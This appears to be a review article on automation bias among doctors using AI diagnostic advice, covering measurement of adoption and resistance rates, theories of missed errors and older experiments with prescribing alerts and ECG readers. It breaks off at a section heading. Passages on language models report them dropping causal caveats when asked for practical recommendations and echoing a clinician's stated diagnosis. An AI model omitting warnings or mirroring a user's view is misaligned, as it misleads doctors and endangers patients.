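# Automation bias when doctors use AI diagnostic advice that is partly wrong

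## What automation bias is and how it is counted

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Medical researchers study it as part of clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician advice, an alert or a suggested diagnosis about a particular patient. Examples include warnings in prescribing systems, programs that read scans or electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity) and, more recently, language models such as ChatGPT, which answer in free text. These systems are usually right and usually help. In their systematic review *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) noted that most research found better overall performance with decision support but often overlooked the new errors that the software can introduce.

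An invented case, similar to a hypothetical one in *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, shows one such error. A doctor in an emergency department examines a man with slight ECG changes and atypical chest pain. She suspects a heart attack and is about to order troponin, a blood test for damage to the heart muscle, but first she types the findings into a language model. According to the reply, pain on pressing the chest wall makes a muscular cause more likely, so the troponin test can wait. The first claim is true, but the second is wrong for this patient, who is having a heart attack. The doctor settles on a strained muscle and puts off the test.

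A harmful reversal is a change from a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing advice. For example, a doctor might have the right diagnosis, read wrong advice and give up the diagnosis.

### The terms

In a much-quoted definition from Mosier and colleagues, automation bias means treating automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental short cut. Both *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) and *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated hiring, use it. By this definition, the bias is a way of working, and errors are a consequence.

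A clinician makes a commission error when she follows wrong advice, as the doctor above did. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease consultation, gives another possible example, in which a doctor starts antiretroviral drugs too early in a patient who has HIV and a cryptococcal (fungal) infection. An omission error is a failure to notice or act because the system gave no prompt, as when a doctor prescribes a dangerous combination of drugs because no warning appeared. Language models make the distinction a little less clear, since a doctor can receive a long, confident answer that leaves out the one diagnosis that matters, then miss that diagnosis because nothing prompted her to consider it.

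Complacency is reduced checking of a system because it has been reliable. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* lists multitasking and the end of a shift as conditions that make it worse. Complacency and automation bias overlap, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) traces both largely to attention, but they differ in what a researcher can observe. A complacent doctor whose software happens to be right all week makes no errors, so counting errors won't reveal her complacency.

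### Two ways for advice to be partly wrong

A system may be right in some cases and wrong in others, as when an ECG program names the correct rhythm on nine tracings and the wrong one on the tenth. Or a single answer may mix right and wrong claims, like the reply about the chest pain. Most of the older experiments test the first kind of error, because an alert or a one-word label is usually too short to mix right and wrong claims. Language models can make both kinds of error.

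*Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence* gives examples of AI advice that is partly wrong. Three critical care physicians reviewed 20 cases in which a language model had recommended a form of breathing support. The recommendations agreed with published guidelines in 95% of cases, but the reviewers found clinically significant errors in the explanation in three cases and missing clinically important information in six.

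Advice that is partly wrong is hard to score. If a model names the right disease but gives a bad reason for dismissing a dangerous alternative, whether the advice counts as right depends on what the researcher asks the doctor to submit. A doctor who submits only a diagnosis can get full marks while holding a false belief that will matter at the next step of treatment. The usual method avoids this problem by marking each piece of advice as either right or wrong.

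### Inferring detection from behaviour

Experimenters cannot directly observe whether a doctor notices an error in the AI's advice. They have her final answer, and sometimes an earlier answer or a log of the references she opened. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, accordingly treat reliance as behaviour and trust as an attitude, and point out that people can follow an adviser they distrust or overrule one they trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance with two parts, telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference, of which experimenters can observe only the second.

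A doctor's final decision does not always show whether she noticed that the advice was wrong. If she keeps her correct diagnosis despite wrong advice, she may have spotted the error, or she may have skimmed the advice and ignored it. If she follows wrong advice, she may have failed to check it, but Lyell and colleagues cite experiments in which some people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice, an effect known as "looking but not seeing".

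A doctor giving the same wrong answer as the computer is, on its own, weak evidence of automation bias. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw an incorrect AI suggestion submitted a matching diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%). When the software generated an incorrect suggestion that physicians never saw, they still matched it in 19 of 47 consultations (40.4%). The difference was not statistically significant. Much of the agreement that seems to be caused by the AI may instead be error overlap, the degree to which clinician and system go wrong on the same cases.

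### The table and the two rates

To separate influence from coincidence, researchers can record the clinician's answer before the advice and again after it. Each case then falls into one of four cells, according to whether the clinician was right at first and whether the advice was right. Schemmer and colleagues define two rates on the cells where clinician and advice disagree:

- **Adoption rate** (their "relative AI reliance", RAIR) = cases where the clinician was wrong, the advice was right and the clinician took the advice ÷ all cases where the clinician was wrong and the advice right.
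- **Resistance rate** (their "relative self-reliance", RSR) = cases where the clinician was right, the advice was wrong and the clinician kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the clinician was right and the advice wrong.

They leave out the cases of initial agreement because, when the same answer stands at every step, nobody can tell whose judgement carried it.

In an invented example, a clinician makes a yes-or-no diagnosis for each of 1,000 patients. She is right in 75% of cases on her own, and the advice is right in 90%. Their errors are independent, so the system is as likely to be wrong about patients she misdiagnoses as about those she diagnoses correctly. Adoption and resistance are both 60%. She keeps her answer whenever the system agrees with it.

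| | Advice right (900) | Advice wrong (100) |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right at first (750)** | 675: both right, no change | 75: she keeps the right answer in 45 and loses it in 30 |
| **Clinician wrong at first (250)** | 225: she takes the advice in 135 and keeps her error in 90 | 25: both wrong, no change |

She ends with 675 + 135 + 45 = 855 correct diagnoses, so her accuracy has risen from 75% to 85.5%. Thirty patients for whom she had the right diagnosis have lost it. The two results sit together easily, because the advice gives her 225 chances to gain and only 75 to lose. Average accuracy records the net of the two flows and nothing about the size of either. Quite different clinicians can arrive at the same average:

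| Adoption | Resistance | Final accuracy | Correct diagnoses lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.7% | 100% | 85.5% | 0 |
| 60% | 60% | 85.5% | 30 |
| 80% | 0% | 85.5% | 75 |
| 100% | 0% | 90% | 75 |

The clinician in the bottom row has the best average of the four, even though she copies the system every time and so never catches an error. Schemmer and colleagues set a stricter standard. They consider reliance appropriate only if the person with advice outperforms both the person alone and the system alone. The clinician in the example cannot meet this standard through better resistance alone, because with adoption still at 60%, perfect resistance would bring her to 88.5%, below the system's 90%.

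Real studies show the same pattern of gains and losses. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions before and after seeing a language model's answer. Mean accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* reported no such losses. Physicians in that study made 1,680 paired diagnoses, corrected 435 and changed none from right to wrong. This does not establish that they would always resist wrong advice, because the count could also be zero if the model seldom erred where the physicians were right.

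The opposite failure, under-reliance, accounts for the 90 patients in the example whose doctors kept a wrong diagnosis despite correct advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus (a change in the lining of the gullet that can precede cancer), examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached wrong diagnoses in 16% of cases.

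Neither rate means much without the other. Suppose someone settles every disagreement by a lottery that favours the computer 60% of the time. Her adoption rate is 60% and her resistance rate 40%, with no discernment at all. The clinician in the example takes right advice in 60% of disagreements and wrong advice in 40%, so her discernment amounts to 20 percentage points. (Some of that could be self-knowledge: a doctor who gives way whenever she feels unsure will score well without finding any fault in the advice.)

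Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Participants who received AI advice without explanations had a resistance rate of 71.9%, which the researchers took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But their adoption rate was 29.6%. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer about 30% of the time when it was right and about 28% of the time when it was wrong. This seems much more like a general reluctance to switch than an ability to detect wrong advice.

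Researchers also disagree about how to label the 25 cases where the clinician and the system were both wrong initially. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) lists the competing labels. An older convention counts a wrong answer as over-reliance whenever it follows wrong advice, even if the person began with that answer. The clinician in the example over-relied in 55 of 100 cases by that convention, and in 30 of 75 by Schemmer and colleagues' count. The gap between the two grows when the clinician and the system are wrong about more of the same patients. If she was initially wrong about all 100 patients the system misdiagnosed, she would have no correct diagnosis for bad advice to change, but 100 patients would have a wrong diagnosis shared by her and the system.

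### What a study compares

The apparent size of automation bias depends heavily on what a study sets wrong advice against.

Comparing wrong advice with no advice measures how much worse clinicians do than they would have done alone. Comparing wrong advice with right advice gives a larger figure, because it also counts the help that misled clinicians missed. The clinician in the example is right in 75% of cases alone, in 90% when the advice is right (810 of 900) and in 45% when it is wrong (45 of 100). Her accuracy with wrong advice is therefore 30 points lower than with no advice and 45 points lower than with right advice.

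Lyell and colleagues compared incorrect decision support with both no support and correct support in a single experiment, in which 120 senior medical students used a simulated prescribing system. The students missed a dangerous prescription in 49.1% of scenarios without support, 8.3% with correct support and 77.8% with incorrect support. The miss rate with incorrect support was therefore about 29 percentage points higher than with no support and about 70 points higher than with correct support.

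*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians. One group could consult unmodified ChatGPT-4o recommendations, and the other could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of six cases. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, measures automation bias as the difference in accuracy between the groups. That difference was 14 points. It is a fair estimate of how much less accurate physicians are with flawed advice than with good advice, but the trial had no unaided group, so it cannot show that they would have done better without ChatGPT.

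Comparing a clinician's answers to the same case before and after advice lets researchers count reversals and compute both rates. However, people also change their minds for reasons other than the advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians corrected 384 errors after AI support and abandoned 46 correct diagnoses. In 33 of those 46 cases, the first diagnosis had matched the AI's, so a contrary recommendation could not have caused the change. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the model's effect from the effect of thinking about the case again.

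Asking doctors for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice may also protect them from automation bias. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports research in which clinicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgement. A study that compares doctors' answers before and after they see the advice therefore probably understates harmful reliance in clinics where the advice is on the screen from the start.

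### Specialists and the question of transfer

Much of the research on overreliance concerns alerts, labels and scores, and often involves students or general clinicians. Its findings may not transfer to a specialist who consults a language model about a complex case. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review, calls it plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly.

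"Specialist" can mean an expert in the field or an expert in the specific kind of case. A dermatologist with twenty years in practice is an expert in skin disease, but she may have seen a particular rare disorder only twice. More senior doctors do seem to resist the AI's advice more. In the ear study, otology professors accepted the AI's recommendation in 65.8% of disagreements, compared with 84.0% for senior residents. Yet when the professors rejected it, their final diagnosis was correct in only 11 of 26 cases.

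In complex cases, a doctor is likely to have the first kind of expertise without the second, and she also has the most reason to consult a language model. She will make fewer correct initial diagnoses that bad advice could overturn and more errors that good advice could fix, but she will also have less case-specific knowledge for telling good advice from bad. It is unclear beforehand whether her adoption and resistance rates would resemble those of a student using a prescribing alert or those of the same dermatologist on a case she sees every week.

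## Theory: why people miss the errors of a system that is usually right

Much of the early research on automation bias comes from aviation and process control, where one person has to monitor several things at once. The leading explanation from that work is that people have limited attention, so they stop monitoring a system that has been right a hundred times in a row, which is fairly sensible.

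### The attention account

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier experiments, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attribute these missed errors to attention. For example, an ECG program might name the right rhythm on every tracing a doctor sees for weeks. She has other patients waiting, so she shifts her attention to them. She still reads the program's label, but she checks the tracing itself less often and less closely. When the program then gets one wrong, she misses the error, even though the tracing shows it, because she didn't look at the tracing or looked without taking it in.

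The habit of not checking also reinforces itself, because a doctor who accepts a correct label unchecked saves a minute with no bad result. She has little reason to start checking again until an error does visible harm.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that people become complacent when manual tasks compete with the automated task for their attention. They found this in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. If this holds in medicine, specialists cannot rely on experience alone to protect them. It may not, because skill at monitoring a cockpit is different from knowledge of a disease.

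Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people complete four 30-minute sessions on a simple flight simulator. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they also had to notice any malfunction the routine missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those with the variable one.

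Some routines in the constant condition were consistently poor, so predictability may be enough to make people complacent, even when a system performs badly. The failures were easy to see for anyone looking for them. When participants did only the monitoring task, without steering or managing fuel, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested what people do when they can check a computer against a better source. In their experiment, 80 students did a simulated flight task using instruments, and half also had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The researchers told both groups that the instruments were 100% reliable, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The computer was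 very reliable but not perfect.

The students without the computer did better. Those who had it missed events it failed to flag (omission errors) and followed its recommendations even when their training and the instruments contradicted them (commission errors). Lack of information can't explain this, because the correct reading was on the panel. But students in a laboratory have little at stake, and the experimenters decide how often the aid fails. The result shows that an aid can make people worse at handling its failures, though it could still make flying safer overall.

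If the attention account is right, medical trials that plant errors in three of six cases should underestimate how often doctors miss errors in ordinary use. A participant in such a trial has no long run of good advice behind her and may soon notice that something is off. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, examined the first failure after repeated exposure to automation that worked correctly, which is close to the position of a doctor whose software has been right all month.

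### When checking is harder than accepting

*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) disputes the prevailing view in human factors research (the study of how people work with machines) that automation bias occurs only when people are multitasking. That view fits the single-task result, which suggests that a doctor with nothing else to do should catch the computer's mistakes. From 890 papers, Lyell and Coiera selected 40, six of them in health care. In every study, participants could do the task by hand and verify whether the automation was correct. Lyell and Coiera then rated each task for verification complexity, roughly the mental work needed to check the output.

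Automation bias also appeared in single tasks, which typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring and had high verification complexity. In the flight simulator, someone checking an automated monitor might only have to glance at a gauge. To check a computer's diagnosis, a doctor has to read the history, weigh the findings and consider the alternatives, which is most of the work the computer was supposed to save her, while accepting the diagnosis takes only a click. On this view, bias appears when checking is harder than accepting, whether the difficulty comes from other tasks or from the case itself.

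The evidence for this is only suggestive. Lyell and Coiera compared tasks across studies that differed in many other ways, and noted that few studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites a report by Heudel and colleagues that also supports the idea, describing automation bias as especially pronounced in ambiguous or low-prevalence cases, under time pressure, and where the interface encourages acceptance by default.

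The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues tested the idea more directly and did not support it. The students had to write three prescriptions in simple scenarios and eight in complex ones, which also had more patient details to check against each drug. They found the complex scenarios more demanding, but neither complexity nor interruptions affected how often they made automation bias errors.

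*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) used the experiment's logs to examine what the students had checked. The researchers had told them that alerts could be wrong, shown them how to look up a drug in a built-in reference and instructed them to believe the reference over the alert. Students checked less when they had alerts. In scenarios where they opened the reference at all, they spent 34% of their time reading it without alerts, 18.2% with correct alerts and 26.6% with incorrect alerts.

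Fewer students looked up the dangerous drug when the software gave no warning about it than when they had no software. When the software correctly flagged the drug, they looked it up about as often as students working unaided. Alerts seem to act partly as a guide to what to check, and a doctor who uses them that way will tend to miss problems they don't flag.

Some participants missed the dangerous prescription even after opening the reference that described the danger. This happened to 46% of participants who received incorrect alerts and 35% of those who received no alerts. Much of this failure is therefore ordinary inattention or misreading, which would exist without any automation, so the 46% figure alone overstates the support for "looking but not seeing".

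An earlier analysis of the same experiment found that students who made omission errors had experienced lower cognitive load than those who avoided them. This counts against the idea that people rely on software because they are overwhelmed, but it fits the idea that they skip checks that take effort, since skipping a check makes the task easier. The study doesn't show whether low effort caused the errors or only accompanied the decision not to check.

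### Rare errors

Research on visual search gives another reason to expect missed errors. In a typical experiment, people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. They miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, partly because they give up sooner when most searches find nothing.

A doctor checking a computer's advice is looking for wrong recommendations. As the system improves, these become rarer, so she will probably miss a larger share of them. In an invented example, a system is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and the doctor misses 30% of the errors, so 30 reach patients. An upgrade cuts the errors to 10, and she now misses 60% of them, so 6 reach patients. Patients are better off even though she has become much worse at catching errors.

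In this example the upgrade could not have increased the total harm, since even a doctor who missed all ten errors would let through fewer than thirty. It could have done so if the doctor had initially caught 95 of the 100 errors and then missed all ten after the upgrade, letting through ten instead of five. Human review therefore adds less protection to a good system than its record with a worse system would suggest. It is uncertain how far the effect extends to reading advice, because judging whether an argument is sound is a different task from spotting an object in a picture.

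### Following advice as a bet

A doctor who follows a system that is more accurate than she is may be making a reasonable choice, even though the system will sometimes be wrong. Some missed errors may therefore not be the failures of effort that the explanations so far have suggested.

Suppose a clinician gives the right yes-or-no diagnosis with probability p, an adviser does so with probability a, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. The adviser is the one who is right with probability a(1 − p), and the clinician is the one with probability p(1 − a). When they disagree, the chance that the adviser is right is therefore:

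a(1 − p) / [a(1 − p) + p(1 − a)]

In the earlier 1,000-case example, the system's accuracy a is 0.9 and the clinician's accuracy p is 0.75, so the chance that the system is right when they disagree is 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.075), or 75%. A clinician who knows nothing about a case beyond these two averages should side with the system every time they disagree, which gives her the system's accuracy of 90%.

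To beat the system's 90% accuracy, she has to adopt most of its right advice when she was wrong and resist some of its wrong advice when she was right. Her total is the 675 cases where both were right, plus 225 times her adoption rate and 75 times her resistance rate. It exceeds 900 only if three times the adoption rate plus the resistance rate exceeds 3. For the clinician with 60% on both rates, that sum is 2.4. For someone who adopted 90% of right advice and resisted 40% of wrong advice, it would be 3.1, and her accuracy would be 90.75%, less than one percentage point better than copying the system.

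The 3 in this condition is the odds that the adviser is right in a disagreement, and it changes with the accuracy of both parties:

| Clinician alone | System | System right when they disagree | Adoption rate needed to beat the system, even with perfect resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 50% | above 0% |
| 75% | 90% | 75% | above 67% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% | above 89% |
| 75% | 99% | 97% | above 97% |

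A specialist working on familiar ground might be in the top row. Her judgement is as good as the system's, and any ability to tell good advice from bad will put her ahead of it. The same specialist facing a disorder she has seen only twice could be in the third row, where each piece of right advice she rejects does a lot of harm. In the bottom row, the system has improved to 99% accuracy, and a clinician who rejects more than about 3% of its right advice does worse than one who accepts all of the system's advice.

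So it would be odd to call all deference a bias. In the 1,000 cases, a clinician who always defers does so 300 times, and is right 225 times and wrong 75 times. The same reasoning applies to advice from a colleague, and wrong advice from a person may mislead doctors just as much as wrong advice from an AI.

Deference becomes a bias when someone has better information within reach and doesn't use it or gives it too little weight. Skitka and colleagues' students had instruments that they knew to be perfectly reliable, and the prescribing students had a reference that they knew to trust over the alerts, so neither group had to guess whether the advice was right. The decision is harder when checking takes real time and may not settle the question. Whether to check then depends on how likely the advice is to be wrong, how bad the error would be, and how much time and money the check takes. The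 formula leaves out the last two. In the emergency department, a 75% chance that the language model is right about a strained muscle is a bad reason to put off a troponin test, because the test is cheap and an untreated heart attack can be fatal.

Relying on the system can also go wrong because the clinician misjudges its accuracy for the case in front of her. A system that is right in 90% of all cases may be right in only 60% of cases of that kind. If she still trusts it as if it were right 90% of the time, she is making a mistake about probability, even if she is paying full attention.

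She also cannot use the formula unless she has an answer of her own. In the example, when clinician and system independently agree, they are right in 675 of 700 cases, or 96%, but when they disagree, the system is right in 75%. Disagreement therefore warns her that a case needs another look, and a clinician who reads the system's answer before thinking about the case may never get that warning.

### When both make the same mistakes

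The sums above assume that errors are independent, which is probably wrong. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, give two reasons to expect the errors of clinicians and language models to overlap. Some cases are hard for anyone, and a model trained on text written by people may pick up the same shortcuts that mislead doctors. They cite a software experiment in which 27 independently developed versions of a program failed together substantially more often than independence would predict.

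Their illustration uses 1,000 invented cases. The clinician errs in 9.5% and the model in 7.5%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases. In the illustration, both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many. A hospital would find a difference of this size hard to detect, because it would be counting only about 15 shared errors in 1,000 cases. How often clinicians and language models are wrong on the same cases in practice has to be measured.

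In the running example, where the clinician makes 250 errors and the system 100, more overlap has the following effects:

| Errors they share | System right when they disagree | Both wrong when they agree | Best accuracy the clinician could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (independent) | 225 of 300 (75%) | 25 of 700 (4%) | 97.5% |
| 60 | 190 of 230 (83%) | 60 of 770 (8%) | 94% |
| 100 (all the system's errors) | 150 of 150 (100%) | 100 of 850 (12%) | 90% |

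Somewhat surprisingly, overlap makes deferring in a disagreement a better bet here. The danger moves to the cases where clinician and system agree, which are the cases she has least reason to look at again. Overlap also shrinks the reward for good judgement. In the bottom row, a clinician with perfect discernment does no better than one who copies the system, because neither she nor the system ever has the right answer to those last 100 cases. (With more than two possible diagnoses, the two can also disagree and both be wrong, so siding with the system is a worse bet than the formula implies.)

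### Predictions for language models

A language model's advice, unlike an alarm or a label, is several paragraphs long and includes reasons, and the doctor can ask follow-up questions. Each of these differences could make errors easier or harder to catch.

A model that gives reasons could help the doctor catch errors, because naming the finding it relied on gives her something specific to look up. But reasons could also do harm. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, argues that fluent explanations make advice seem more credible, and that a model uses the same voice across very different subjects. If so, the model's reliability could vary from one question to the next, as it did for Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's variable group, without the doctor knowing. Because the model always sounds the same, she may treat its reliability as constant and grow complacent. This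 prediction is untested, and Okumura's remarks about credibility come from earlier literature rather than from his experiments.

His experiments do show that models can omit caveats when someone wants advice. He gave four models statistics about the use of AI in organisations that were too weak to support a causal claim. The models withheld judgement in 91.7% to 100% of trials when he asked for academic scrutiny, but in only 6.7% to 18.3% when he asked for practical recommendations. The scenarios were not medical, but a doctor who asks what to do next is also asking for a practical recommendation, so she may be least likely to see a warning when she is about to act.

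The reduced effort that makes these systems attractive may also keep doctors from noticing that they are missing errors. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a crossover study in which Ong and colleagues had clinicians work on challenging ophthalmology cases with and without conversational AI. With the AI, clinicians felt more confident and less burdened, even when they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases.

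An answer that makes many claims can easily contain an error even when each claim is reliable. If an answer contains 20 independent claims and each is 97% reliable, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.97^20, or about 54%, so about 46% of such answers contain at least one error. Yet a doctor reading claim by claim encounters an error only about once in 33 claims, which is rare enough to make people careless when they search. Spot checks don't help much. If one of the 20 claims is wrong and she checks five at random, she has a one in four chance of finding the error.

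The 46% figure assumes that errors are independent. Claims in one answer often rest on a shared premise, so errors should cluster. If they clustered completely, only 3% of answers would contain an error, but every claim in those answers would be wrong. Many errors would also be harmless. Still, doctors should miss more errors in longer answers, because longer answers take more time to check. This prediction is untested, but researchers could test it by giving doctors the same wrong claim in short and long answers.

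Dialogue is the most hopeful difference, since a doctor can't ask an alert why it fired. In Okumura's second experiment, a one-sentence request to reconsider the judgement in terms of causal relationships restored caution in 71.4% to 100% of cases. A quick question that exposes a weak argument would reduce the effort of checking, and the verification account predicts that doctors would then catch more errors.

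When a doctor questions the system about its advice, the second answer is not an independent check, because it comes from the same system that made the error. The answer may also shift towards what she has already said. Amoei and colleagues cite a post hoc analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial, in which the model's answer included every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48% of the time when the clinician went first, but only 3% when the model went first. A doctor who explains her theory before asking for an opinion may therefore mistake the system's repetition of it for confirmation.

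A doctor also has to suspect a problem before she questions the model. Dialogue should therefore help most against commission errors, where the advice says something she can doubt. It should help less when the model leaves out the diagnosis that matters, unless she routinely asks what is missing. Whether questioning a model reduces either kind of error among doctors is again untested, at least as a prediction of these theories.

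## Experiments with prescribing aids, ECG readers and diagnostic programs

Long before language models, researchers tested what happens when software gives doctors wrong advice. Each program did one narrow job, such as checking a prescription, naming a heart rhythm or listing possible diagnoses. The field grew out of these experiments, most of which are more than ten years old.

Goddard and colleagues reviewed these experiments together with similar research from aviation and elsewhere, 74 studies in all, and calculated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), gives the counts behind this figure, which come from only four studies. Hillson (1995) had people read ECGs alongside written cases, with or without the computer's report. Tsai (2003) had 30 physicians read ECGs with or without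 the computer's interpretation. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, Southern and Arnsten (2009) showed a single ECG to 105 residents (doctors in specialty training). Sowan (2006) had nurses look for errors in computer-generated or handwritten orders for children's drug infusions.

| Study | Wrong decisions with wrong advice | Wrong decisions without it | Risk ratio |
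|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) | 1.24 |
| Tsai | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) | 1.19 |
| Southern and Arnsten | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) | 1.57 |
| Sowan | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) | 1.31 |
| All four | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) | 1.26 (weighted) |

Wrong advice raised the error rate by about 12 percentage points, or one extra wrong decision for every eight or nine pieces of wrong advice. People were already wrong 42% of the time without it, so many of the errors that seem to come from following the computer would have happened anyway.

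A 26% rise in errors means little without the starting error rate. For an expert who is wrong in 5% of cases, it would be a rise to only 6.3%. But an expert also has far more correct answers that wrong advice could change. If it led her to replace one in ten of them with a wrong answer, her error rate would go from 5% to 14.5%, nearly three times as high.

The pooled figure is also less certain than its 95% confidence interval (1.11 to 1.44) suggests. Tsai's 30 physicians made 360 of the 834 decisions, and the calculation treats decisions by the same person as independent. Sowan compared two ways of presenting an order, rather than advice with no advice. The four studies are decent evidence that wrong advice does harm, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how much harm it does.

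### Prescribing advice

Goddard also ran her own experiment, with 26 general practitioners (GPs) in Britain's National Health Service. The GPs read 20 short cases online, and for each one they typed a prescription and rated their confidence in it. A simulated system then recommended a treatment, and they could change their answer. Its recommendations were right in 14 cases and wrong in six, and Goddard randomised which cases got the wrong ones. She did not let GPs reread a case after seeing the advice, to limit changes that came merely from a second look.

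Across 520 cases, the share of right prescriptions rose from 50.4% to 58.3% after the GPs saw the advice. They corrected 68 wrong prescriptions but changed 27 right ones to wrong ones, and 15 of the 26 GPs made at least one such harmful change. Goddard calculated the rate of automation bias as 5.2% by dividing those 27 changes by all 520 cases. In most of the 520, the GP could not have made this error, because the advice was right or the GP's first answer was already wrong.

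Because Goddard assigned the wrong advice at random, her counts give a rough estimate of the adoption and resistance rates. About half of the first answers were right, so GPs should have started with a right answer in about 79 of the 156 cases with wrong advice. If all 27 reversals happened in those 79 cases, GPs gave up a right answer 34% of the time, a resistance rate of 66%. By the same reasoning, GPs started with a wrong answer and received right advice in about 181 cases. They corrected 68 answers, so their adoption rate was about 38%.

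They were therefore barely more willing to follow right advice than wrong advice. Goddard reached a similar conclusion by another route. Of the 95 switches that changed whether an answer was right, 28.4% were for the worse, and she could not distinguish this from the 30% she would expect by chance. (With 26 GPs, she could have missed a modest ability to tell good advice from bad.)

On the same estimate, the GPs kept a wrong prescription despite correct advice about 113 times, roughly four times as often as they abandoned a correct one after wrong advice. A GP who copied every recommendation would have been right in 70% of cases.

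GPs tended to switch when they felt unsure. On a six-point scale, their confidence averaged 3.76 before a switch and 4.5 when they kept their answer. Those who trusted the simulator switched more often, but Goddard asked about this trust after the last case, so agreeing with the advice may have caused it. Trust in decision support generally, which she asked about beforehand, made no difference. At the end, four GPs called the advice unreliable, but all four had changed some prescriptions after seeing it, and two had made harmful reversals.

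GPs with more years in practice switched less (rank correlation −0.61), but they were not significantly more accurate before or after the advice. They also made fewer harmful reversals, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Experience seems to have made doctors in this small group harder to persuade, but no better at judging when to follow the advice.

Goddard had aimed for 72 participants and had to drop a planned test of time pressure. A mailing company emailed 3,005 GPs for her, but only 119 opened the message and 23 visited the study website. GPs who volunteer for a study of prescribing software may well differ from those who don't.

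Lyell and colleagues tested 120 medical students, a larger sample than Goddard's, and unlike Goddard they included a condition without advice. Each student worked through three scenarios with no alerts, three with correct alerts and three with incorrect alerts. Every scenario included one dangerous drug. In the incorrect-alert scenarios, the software gave no warning about the dangerous drug and raised a false alarm about a safe one, so students could make an omission error, a commission error or both.

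| Share of scenarios in which students | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| prescribed the dangerous drug (omission error) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| left out the safe drug (commission error) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Compared with no alerts, missing warnings raised omission errors by 29 percentage points, and false alarms raised commission errors by 57. The gap looks much larger in ratios, with omission errors rising 1.6-fold and commission errors almost ninefold, because students without alerts seldom left out a safe drug. False alarms may also be easier to follow, since leaving out a drug can feel like the cautious choice.

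Adding the two kinds of error together, students made about 57 errors per 100 scenarios without alerts, 14 with correct alerts and 142 with incorrect ones. As a rough estimate, the alerts would reduce total errors as long as they were wrong in fewer than about a third of scenarios.

That threshold assumes that students would check just as carefully if errors were rare. According to the attention account, they would check less carefully. But even if they missed every unflagged danger and followed every false alarm, the threshold would fall only to about 23%. The calculation treats a missed danger and a needlessly omitted drug as equally bad, although one of the dangerous prescriptions was potentially lethal.

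The students averaged 24 years old, and only seven of them reported any training in electronic prescribing. The researchers chose errors so serious that nobody should ever prescribe the drug, yet students working without alerts missed about half of them. Experienced prescribers would presumably miss fewer. It is harder to say how much wrong alerts would mislead them, because they would make more correct decisions that an alert could overturn, but would also have more knowledge to help them reject bad advice.

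### Computer-read ECGs

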